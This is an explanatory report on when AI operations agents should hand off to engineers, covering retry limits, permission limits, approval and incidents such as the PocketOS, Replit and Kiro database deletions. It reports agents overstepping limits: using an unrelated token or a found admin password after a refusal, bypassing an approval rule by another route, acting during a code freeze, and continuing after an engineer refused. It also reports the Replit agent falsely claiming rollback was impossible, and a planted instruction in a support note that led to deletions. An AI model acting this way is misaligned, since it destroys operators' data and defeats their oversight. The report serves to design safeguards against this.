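DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that situation. The model made a prediction, then either acted on it or handed off. GPT-5-mini's threshold for acting was an accuracy of about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano, from the same family, was about 91%. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and situation.

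The researchers then told two of the models that an error is four times as bad as a handoff, as in the example above. Given this and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. Training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%, but its instructions included the accuracy figure, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Nobody can give a remediation agent an exact figure for its next repair, and when the researchers removed the figure from the instructions, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

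A system can update its estimate of an agent's chance of success while the agent works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, tested this on a small coding model, using signals such as the model's uncertainty about each next word. When the estimate fell too low, a larger model took over. On 257 programming tasks, the small model alone solved 62.3%. The two models together solved about 75%, with 30% less computation than a system that let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand off.

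Shaikh's rule also allows for a helper who may fail. Ignoring the cost of finishing the work, the agent should hand off if its chance of success is below

q − (cost of a handoff / cost of an error),

where q is the chance that the helper succeeds. With the same 60 and 240 minutes, the threshold is 75% for a perfect helper but 55% for one who succeeds 80% of the time. Tasks that are hard for the agent are often hard for the helper too. In the experiment, the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model had failed.

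The method breaks down when the agent is confident and wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some tasks that were bound to fail the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failing tasks looked successful, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent handed off less often. The checkout restart is this kind of error, and catching it requires a better measurement rather than a better threshold.

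Agents are also slow to recognize that they are failing. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, software bugs and warehouse management. At each step, the model estimated how much more of its budget it would need or said that the task had become impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

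A late warning is still useful. Stopping each run when the agent first called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In incident response, a mistaken "impossible" leads to an unnecessary handoff, which is usually less harmful than a false pass. An agent's statement that it can't finish therefore deserves more weight than a statement that it can.

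An agent may keep trying even when it recognizes that its attempts are failing. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time but kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on 1 of 284 questions, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

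Telling the agents to stop after five useless results worked only partly, as did telling them what each search cost. Three smaller models didn't stop at the right time even when they could see a running count of useless results. When Zhang and colleagues enforced the rule by having the surrounding software remove every option except answering, all the models given a broken search tool succeeded more often. Newer models may need this enforcement less, since Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping partly on the evidence without being prompted to. But it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

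### Questions are different from handoffs

An agent can also ask an engineer a question and then carry on. For example, it might ask whether anyone is working on the checkout database before it restarts the service. One question takes less of the engineer's time than a handoff, but ten may take more.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited how many questions agents could ask simulated customers. It scored the burden on the customer by counting questions and adding a penalty for unclear or unnecessary ones.

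| Limit on questions | Reduction in burden | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Instructing the agents to be sparing reduced the burden by only 16%, so a fixed limit controlled them much better. The quality of the questions mattered too. In one set of telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per task and gained 31.9 points.

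In the experiment, an agent that ran out of questions had to continue without asking. That rule would be dangerous for a remediation agent, which might guess whether a file is safe to delete. If the agent has used up its questions and still needs an answer before it can act safely, it should hand off.

### Fixed limits and the agent's own judgment

These results favor enforcing limits in the software around the agent. Bilal and colleagues also recommend gates that an agent can't bypass, with stricter gates for agents that have more authority. An agent's reasoning can't override a limit built into the tool that runs its commands, and engineers can test that limit without testing the model.

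But fixed limits are crude. In the cost example, a limit of two attempts hands off 498 of 1,000 incidents, including 227 that the agent could eventually have repaired. The number of attempts can also be a poor sign of trouble, as it was in the tests of STRATUS with added disturbances.

It is probably best to let the agent hand off before it reaches a limit but never continue past one. The software can also use the agent's judgment without leaving the decision to the agent, as it did when it counted the search results that agents had called useless. After each repair attempt, the agent could record whether the result supports its diagnosis, and the software could page an engineer after two results that don't.

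A limit can also apply to one type of incident. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* proposes five levels of authority for an agent, from giving advice to revising its own procedures. If the agent's failure rate on one type of incident passes a threshold, a circuit breaker lowers its authority for that type. For example, an agent that fails on four of its last ten database locks would need approval to clear database locks but could still renew expired certificates by itself.

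Different escalation triggers detect different problems, and each has a blind spot:

| Escalation trigger | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt limit is reached | An incident that is probably beyond the agent | A wrong repair that passes on the first attempt |
| A risk limit rules out every useful repair | Repairs too dangerous to make without approval | Harm to a service that the dependency map leaves out |
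| Measurements are missing or contradictory | A diagnosis without enough support | Measurements that agree but are all wrong |
| Two results in a row don't fit the diagnosis | A wrong diagnosis | A wrong diagnosis that predicts the same results |
| The agent reports that it can't finish | A problem the agent recognizes | A confident mistake |
| Many services fail at once | A common cause | A large outage that starts in one service |
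| The fault returns after a pass | A false pass | Damage that sets off no alert |
| Failures rise for one type of incident | A weakness in the agent | The first few failures |

The software should check these triggers before every action, not only at the start. In 97 of the 263 cases (37%) in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of situations in which an agent shouldn't act, the reason not to act appeared only after the agent had begun using its tools.

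When an agent hands off a task, it should name the trigger and include the evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for triggers such as lack of progress or a task beyond the agent's abilities. The engineer will use this information to decide what to do first, such as looking for another repair if two restarts failed or restoring the measurement if the connection count is missing.

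Adding triggers also adds unnecessary handoffs. If each of the eight triggers fires wrongly on 3% of incidents, independently of the others, at least one will fire wrongly on about 22%. A team should record which trigger caused each handoff and whether the engineer found a real reason for it, then adjust or remove the triggers that are usually wrong. Triggers for rare but severe failures, such as many services failing at once, are worth keeping even if most of their alarms are false.

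## AI agents that damaged production systems

A limit on attempts can't stop an agent from destroying data on its first attempt. Several language-model agents did serious damage this way in 2025 and 2026. They were coding agents rather than remediation agents, but they had similar access to live systems, and some did the damage while trying to get past a minor obstacle.

### Deleted databases

The clearest case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarizes it along with two others. The agent was working on a staging system, a copy used for testing, when a credential didn't match. Instead of stopping, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The volume held the production database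 and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Railway restored the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the deletion to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to staging. Kaya and colleagues attribute it to the token, which gave the agent far more access than the task needed. The token seems the better thing to fix, because a staging-only token would have prevented the deletion however vague the instruction was.

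In February 2026, an agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. The file was out of date, and when the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, it deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. AWS's support team found another snapshot it held internally, and the data was restored a day later.

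In the best-known case, from July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database while building an application with Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it. The agent's later explanation was that it had "panicked", but an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence, so it isn't clear what problem it was reacting to.

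The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one and it worked, according to his post quoted by LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. When an agent hands off after doing damage, the engineer should therefore check the platform, not the agent, to find out what can be undone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

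In all three cases, the data survived only because a copy existed outside the agent's reach. By contrast, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon disputes the cause of another incident. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that employees told the newspaper AI tools had the same permissions as the person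 using them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which production changes normally require.

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Kiro asks for authorization before it acts by default, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

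These accounts are mostly consistent. Amazon's statement gives no duration and doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete it, but not why it did. A person with the same role could have made the same mistake, though we don't know whether one would have. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that isn't evidence that they are equally rare. Whichever account is right, the main remedy is peer review for production access, which Amazon now requires and which would cover both people and agents.

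### Why a retry limit would not have helped

In each incident, as reported, a single operation did the damage, so a limit of three or even two attempts would have made no difference. PocketOS is a partial exception because the credential mismatch was a failed attempt. An agent allowed no retries would have handed off to a human at that point, provided the software counted switching to another credential as a retry.

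Other limits would have worked better:

| Incident | Escalation trigger | Permission limit |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A credential doesn't work | A token that works only in staging |
| DataTalks.Club | The state file doesn't match what is running | No right to delete databases or snapshots |
| Replit | The plan changes anything during a freeze | Read-only access to production |
| Kiro | The plan deletes a running environment | A second person's approval |

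The handoff trigger has to be in the software that runs the agent's commands. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could ignore it.

If an agent with full access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a database on each attempt, and averages three attempts on each of 1,000 incidents, it will delete about three databases. Limiting it to one attempt per incident reduces this to about one, but gives up every repair that would have worked on a later attempt. Removing its permission to delete databases reduces the number to zero and blocks only the few repairs that require deleting one.

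A retry limit is still useful when an agent keeps repeating an action it should be allowed to take. An agent that restarts a leaking checkout service every hour should have permission to restart it, so only a limit on the number of restarts will stop it.

### Acting on the wrong target

Ji and colleagues measured how often agents make mistakes like the one at PocketOS. Their benchmark has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each task comes with 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The system and the correct action stay the same across all versions. After each run, a fixed program compares the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or did more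 than the task required.

Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The share of all runs was lower, 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often didn't act.

How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" when several objects matched, only 8.6% were. Agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs, so out of every 100, they did the right thing in about 5 and overstepped in about 54. Ambiguity is therefore a good trigger for escalation, because blocking every action with an ambiguous target would prevent about 54 mistakes while also blocking about 5 correct actions.

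The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent's caution is therefore a poor substitute for a blast-radius limit.

Agents also exceeded the task's scope most often on the kind of work that remediation agents do. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% on other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared controls, since a change to traffic routing or alert settings can easily affect more than the intended service.

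The software around an agent affected whether it asked a question. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in another tool, OpenCode, where it more often stopped without a clear question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, so designers should give an agent an explicit way to ask or hand off.

These rates don't predict how often agents cause incidents. The benchmark used mostly deliberately vague instructions, turned off confirmation and replaced some services with imitations. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were fairly small. A remediation agent, by contrast, usually starts from an alert that names a service, although that service may only show the symptom of a fault in another.

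An agent can also make mistakes on a clearly named target if it doesn't inspect the target first. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often misread the files their task depended on or acted without reading them. On tasks that involved running programs, the rate reached 98.5% for the worst combination, and the agents still appeared to finish their work. DataTalks.Club's agent made a similar mistake when it relied on an outdated file.

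### Choosing the wrong repair

An agent can identify the fault correctly and still choose a repair that doesn't fix it. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) injected 302 faults into six services of a demonstration shop. Each model received the logs, measurements and system state, then named the faulty service, the type of fault and a repair. The repair counted as valid if its action and target were on a list prepared for that incident.

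The strongest models, which could retrieve reference material, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But even when they got the service and the fault type right, their repair was invalid 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For instance, a model might correctly find that a service couldn't look up another service's address, then propose a restart, which wouldn't fix the lookup.

These address-lookup faults made up 96 of the 302 incidents, and none of the five models proposed a valid repair for any of them. The best model, GLM, proposed valid repairs for 182 incidents, which is 60% of the total, or 88% if the lookup faults are excluded. All five models did well on faults that a restart or extra servers could fix.

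Some of the failures may also reflect strict grading. About 30% of the invalid plans named a plausible action but left out or misstated a required detail. A fixed rule that mapped the true diagnosis to a repair failed 40.1% of the time, about as often as the best model, so even a correct diagnosis often isn't enough to specify the repair.

Qi and colleagues also ran one model's repairs on a live copy of the shop, and all 146 valid repairs restored service. But they counted a recovery only if the repair was already on the valid list, so the test can't show whether some of the "invalid" repairs would have worked.

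A retry limit is more relevant to this kind of error, since a useless restart wastes time but the agent can usually still try something else. The study graded one plan per incident, so it doesn't show how often a second plan would have been right. It also counted doing nothing as a failure, so its scoring didn't reward handing off.

Agents do worse on live databases with harder faults. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems on 106 problems each in live PostgreSQL databases. The systems had to find the cause among thousands of measurements, then restore the database without breaking safety rules. Human database administrators succeeded in 93.4% of the scenarios, and the best automated system succeeded in 17.9% (19 of 106).

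Agents found the cause in 32.7% of runs, fixed the problem in 19.6% and fixed it safely in 12.4%, averaged over the eight systems. More than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. An agent that retries until the database recovers would keep those unsafe repairs unless its verifier also checked how the agent had made them.

Each system attempted each problem only once, but the gap between people and agents is far too wide to be chance. The gap may have narrowed since July 2026, when the benchmark was published with results for models such as GPT-5.5. On *DiagDBench* (2026), a later ByteDance benchmark for database diagnosis and repair, the best agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and scored 56.24. Most of the others scored below 45. The two benchmarks use different problems and scoring, so they don't show how much agents have improved, but database repair was still hard for a strong model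 in November.

### How well permission limits work

Kaya and colleagues tested permission limits by giving six small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. The tasks included freeing disk space and cleaning up a test environment. In some trials, the agent had the access that comes with a basic installation, which often meant full control. In others, it had a restricted account that could change data but, on most systems, couldn't delete whole tables or their equivalents.

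The restricted account prevented all loss of original data on two of the systems, Valkey and Kafka. On four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, it made almost no difference to that loss because agents could still delete individual records. There, it mainly stopped agents from deleting a backup copy stored beside the data. Many of the record deletions followed an instruction that the researchers had hidden in a customer-support note.

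Restricting a remediation agent's account doesn't prevent all damage, because an agent that must correct customer records needs permission to change them and can use that permission to damage them. Operators could instead give it a tool that changes at most 100 records at a time and saves the old values first. Backups also help. In a separate test without AI models, Kaya and colleagues ran a fixed set of mistakes on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup setup recovered all of the protected data.

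Tighter permissions also create new obstacles for an agent to work around. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in one of the tables, and agents with restricted accounts sometimes found it, mostly after the database had refused a command. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it. Across all models, agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but much the same behavior destroyed PocketOS's database. An agent should hand off to a human after a refused command, and it should not be able to read any password that grants wider access than its own.

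The agent's report can't be the only record of what it did. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, agents that did damage failed to give a usable account at least a fifth of the time, usually because they ran out of turns. An agent that reaches its attempt limit may fail to report for the same reason, so the software should reserve enough turns for a handoff note.

Human approval may not prevent much of this damage, since people who get frequent requests can start approving them by reflex. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, though many of those actions are presumably fine.

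Permissions can also be too tight. In the database incidents that Pinto followed, lack of access held the agent back more than poor reasoning did. The agent mostly lacked read access, which is usually much less dangerous than permission to change things. An agent repairing checkout could be allowed to read the database's connection counts and settings, with passwords and customer details removed, but only be allowed to restart checkout or return it to the previous release.

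## Google's AI Operator: limits and handoff in a deployed system

Google runs an agent called AI Operator that investigates alerts from its live services and repairs some of the faults itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how it works and how a separate service, Actus, restricts what it can do. They say much less about how well its repairs work.

### How AI Operator handles an alert

AI Operator is the first to respond when an alert fires. It then works through a loop:

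1. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers investigated similar incidents.
2. It tests possible explanations and settles on a likely cause.
3. It selects a mitigation and, if the incident is serious, waits for an engineer to approve it.
4. After the mitigation, it waits for a set period.
5. If the alert has cleared, it stops. If not, it investigates again and looks for a new mitigation.

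AI Operator hands off to an engineer immediately if it can't find the cause or the incident falls outside its safe operating limits. It posts its investigation history in Google's incident tool so the engineer doesn't have to repeat the investigation. A full history is less useful to an engineer paged at 3 a.m. than the short handoff note described earlier, but engineers can also watch the agent's reasoning as it works and redirect it at any step.

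The second investigation strengthens the design because it gives the agent a chance to learn why the first repair failed. The stopping rule is weaker because, as Incident-Arena showed, a cleared alert is poor evidence of a lasting repair.

### What Actus checks before a repair

AI Operator can't run its own scripts on live systems. It chooses from a list of tools, such as one that moves traffic elsewhere or one that adds capacity, and sends a request to Actus. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into a concrete plan. Before it carries out the plan, it:

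- does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything
- confirms that the target has an open incident
- looks for other actions already under way
- assesses the current risk, which can depend on recent deployments, other incidents and the time of day.

For an action such as draining a cell (moving traffic away from one group of machines), the safety checks also confirm that the other cells have enough spare capacity and enforce a rate limit across all of Google. The same rules apply to requests from agents and people. These rules would probably have stopped an autoscaler like Reddit's.

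If the risk is too high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request and sends it to an engineer for approval. Draining a cell might therefore go ahead automatically at night but need approval during the evening peak. This is roughly the opposite of the policy that Dai and colleagues trained, which handed off less often when engineers were busy. Google's choice seems safer, but it could create a long queue. If 200 agents each request a restart and one engineer spends a minute on each, the last service waits more than three hours, so related requests need to reach the engineer as a group.

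Google also has an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. Withdrawing permission is the mildest option, since the agents can still investigate and propose repairs. Pausing is riskier because it can leave a repair half done, for instance after traffic has been moved off a cell but before the cell has been restarted. The system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, which repairs Microsoft's Azure network, can similarly restrict itself to giving advice if failures rise sharply across all types of incident.

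Actus is much better suited to stopping dangerous repairs than useless ones. A restart of the leaking checkout service would pass every check on the list, however often the leak returned, because the incident is open, the dry run looks normal and the risk is low.

### Autonomy levels from L0 to L4

Google grades its agents by which parts of the work they do without a person:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve the repair | Carry it out | Manage several steps |
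|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer has to approve a repair, and at L3 for minor incidents, where the agent can repair a small, well-understood fault and notify people about it.

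Retrying doesn't fit neatly into these levels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list trying a different mitigation after the first one fails as an L4 ability, but AI Operator already looks for a new mitigation after a failure. They don't say whether it can carry out the second one without approval. It would be sensible to let the agent make its first attempt at L3 and drop to L2 for any further attempt on the same incident, since a failed attempt makes it more likely that the agent can't resolve the incident.

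The level numbers also mean different things in different systems. At Google's level 2, a person approves each repair in advance, while at level 2 in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, the agent acts alone and a person reviews the repair afterwards.

To move from L2 to L3, an agent has to do well over a sustained period on past incidents for which experts have verified the right mitigation. An answer of "roll back" gets no credit unless the agent names the exact program and version. But the test measures whether the agent matches the engineers, not whether the service stays healthy. If engineers usually restart a leaking service and fix the leak the next day, an agent that only restarts it gets full marks.

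The verified answers may contain errors too. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's system suggests which actions ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves tedious work, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only roughly right.

### What Google's results measure

Google reports that two tools that help engineers investigate incidents have reduced the time it takes to mitigate them. One suggests a likely cause and ways to confirm it, and it cut the average time by 10% in a controlled comparison. The other builds a dashboard for each incident from more than a hundred automated checks, and Google credits it with cutting the time by about 44% for the incidents it supports. Neither figure measures the effect of an agent carrying out repairs by itself.

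AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report the success rate of its autonomous repairs, how often the faults returned, or any limit on the number of attempts. The paper is therefore good evidence of how a large company thinks an agent should work, but only weak evidence that the repairs last. A count of repairs by attempt number, with the share of faults that returned within a week, would be far more informative than another average time.

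### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells a similar product, Azure SRE Agent, and also uses it on its own services. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Together with Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the documentation sets these defaults:

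| Action | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state of an Azure resource | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Restart, resize or reconfigure a resource | Waits for approval | Runs at once |
| Send an email or a Teams message | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Delete an Azure resource | Never runs | Never runs |
| Use Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys | Never runs | Never runs |

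Teams can easily end up with less review than they intended. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and new agents start in it, but a new plan for responding to incidents starts in Autonomous mode. The agent begins with read-only access, so it can't change anything until somebody grants it permission. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a rule that requires the agent to ask before using a tool has no effect in Autonomous mode, because the system approves the request automatically. In Review mode, only administrators can approve a change, but any user can skip the approval step by allowing a tool for one conversation.

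A refused command can also lead to giving the agent wider access. If the agent lacks permission for a repair, it asks an administrator to let it run the command with the administrator's credentials. This is much safer than searching for a password, as the PocketOS agent did, because a person has to agree. But it makes a refusal seem like a routine approval step, when the refusal may be a sign that the agent is working on the wrong thing.

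One of Microsoft's examples closely resembles the checkout leak. At 3:47 a.m., an alert fires because a service is using 94% of its memory. Usage has been climbing since 1:30, and nobody has deployed a release recently. The agent recalls that a restart resolved a similar problem, so it proposes another. An engineer approves, memory falls to 42%, and the agent marks the incident as resolved. The steady climb and the earlier incident point to a leak, so it would be better to record the restart as a temporary mitigation and open a task to find the cause.

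According to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention. The announcement doesn't define "resolved" or report how many faults returned, and "up to" may describe the best services rather than the average. Four days earlier, Microsoft engineers had written that every change the agent makes in production requires human approval. Both statements could be true if many of the resolved incidents needed no change, or if teams use different settings.

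AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, reports that one Azure product group cut its time to mitigate incidents from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes. The two figures may cover different kinds of incident. If nine routine incidents take people half an hour each and a tenth takes 400 hours, the average is about 40.5 hours. An agent that handled only the nine routine ones, in 3 minutes each, would also average 3 minutes but would save only about four hours in total.

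The paper on Azure's networking system comes closer to reporting repair quality. The system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, and fewer than 5% of its repairs are unnecessary. It also monitors for relapse after each repair. But the paper gives no incident counts or recurrence rate, so these figures are difficult to check.

### The case for approving every change

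An engineer may know things that the agent's measurements don't show, such as why somebody changed a setting. In a Microsoft demonstration, a website failed its health check because its database no longer accepted connections from the public internet. The agent restored public access and added a firewall rule, and the site recovered. In a real company, the security team might have closed that access on purpose, and reopening it could do more harm than the outage. An engineer who asked why the access had changed would catch this.

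Approval also helps when the agent's evidence is incomplete. Microsoft describes an agent that had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its hardware. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent found a similar case in its memory in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. The approval rule didn't stop it because the agent sent the command by a route the rule didn't cover. An engineer who was told that two checks were missing would have had good reason to refuse, but approval works only if the agent can't bypass it.

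Google Cloud gives a similar reason for keeping a person involved for now, and expects this to change as engineers gain confidence in the agents and their safety systems. Approval has a limit, though, because an approver can judge whether a repair is safe more easily than whether it will work. In Google Cloud's simulated outage, described earlier, the engineer approved a restart that didn't fix the fault.

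### The case against

The simplest objection is delay. If checkout is down and a restart takes one minute, waiting ten minutes for an engineer to wake up and approve it extends the outage from one minute to eleven. The situation can also change while the agent waits. *AllPath* (2026) describes a share-trading agent whose trades took about 20 to 120 minutes to be approved. Some went through after the price had moved back past the point that triggered them. A repair can go out of date in the same way, so the agent should check the system again after approval.

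Microsoft also argues that if every action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Its engineers are building a separate check that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. Low-risk actions would proceed, and the rest would wait for a person.

A more serious objection is that people approve requests without reviewing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers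 caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product with the automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own systems, where they might have been more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found better human judgment. It had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant, and 7 of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved about 40% of those 7, while an automated reviewer approved about 46%.

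The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were common in Yan's study and rare in Anthropic's. A good remediation agent would also make few bad proposals, so its approvers may behave more like Anthropic's testers. If so, approval becomes less reliable as the agent improves, which is similar to Bainbridge's warning about people who monitor automation.

Approval also depends on manual repair skills that engineers may lose. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to preserve these skills is counterproductive and that engineers should design safety limits instead. That may be right for routine repairs, but Google still relies on engineers to approve the critical ones.

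### When approval is worth the delay

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed repairs are harmful and approval adds ten minutes to each repair. If engineers catch 60% of the harmful ones, each approval prevents an average of 0.03 harmful repairs. Approval is then worthwhile only if a harmful repair delays recovery by more than 10 / 0.03 = 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours. If engineers catch only 13.6%, that threshold rises to about a day.

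On these assumptions, an agent should need approval for a change that could destroy customer data, but not for a restart that might waste a few minutes. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

Teams can also design approval requests so that people review them more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people think harder about a whole plan. Bilal and colleagues recommend showing the approver the scope of the change, any failed checks, the remaining uncertainty and the conditions for undoing it. For checkout, the request might read: "Restart checkout for the third time today. The last two restarts each worked for an hour. The cause is unknown." Most engineers would ask about the cause before approving that request.

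A high approval rate shouldn't be enough to remove the approval step. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of repair they always approve. But software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Teams should check whether approved repairs lasted as well as how often engineers approved them.

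*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing a standard under which a company's claim that people control an agent fails if approval logs show that they accept its proposals reflexively. A team could test for this by occasionally inserting a bad proposal that the system will never carry out, as Anthropic did. If engineers approve most of these, an agent officially at L2 is in practice working at L3.

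A remediation agent should also treat an engineer's refusal of a repair as evidence that it should stop making changes and hand off, unless the engineer tells it what to try next. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue with another approach. If an engineer tells an agent not to restart the database, the agent should not look for another way to take it offline.
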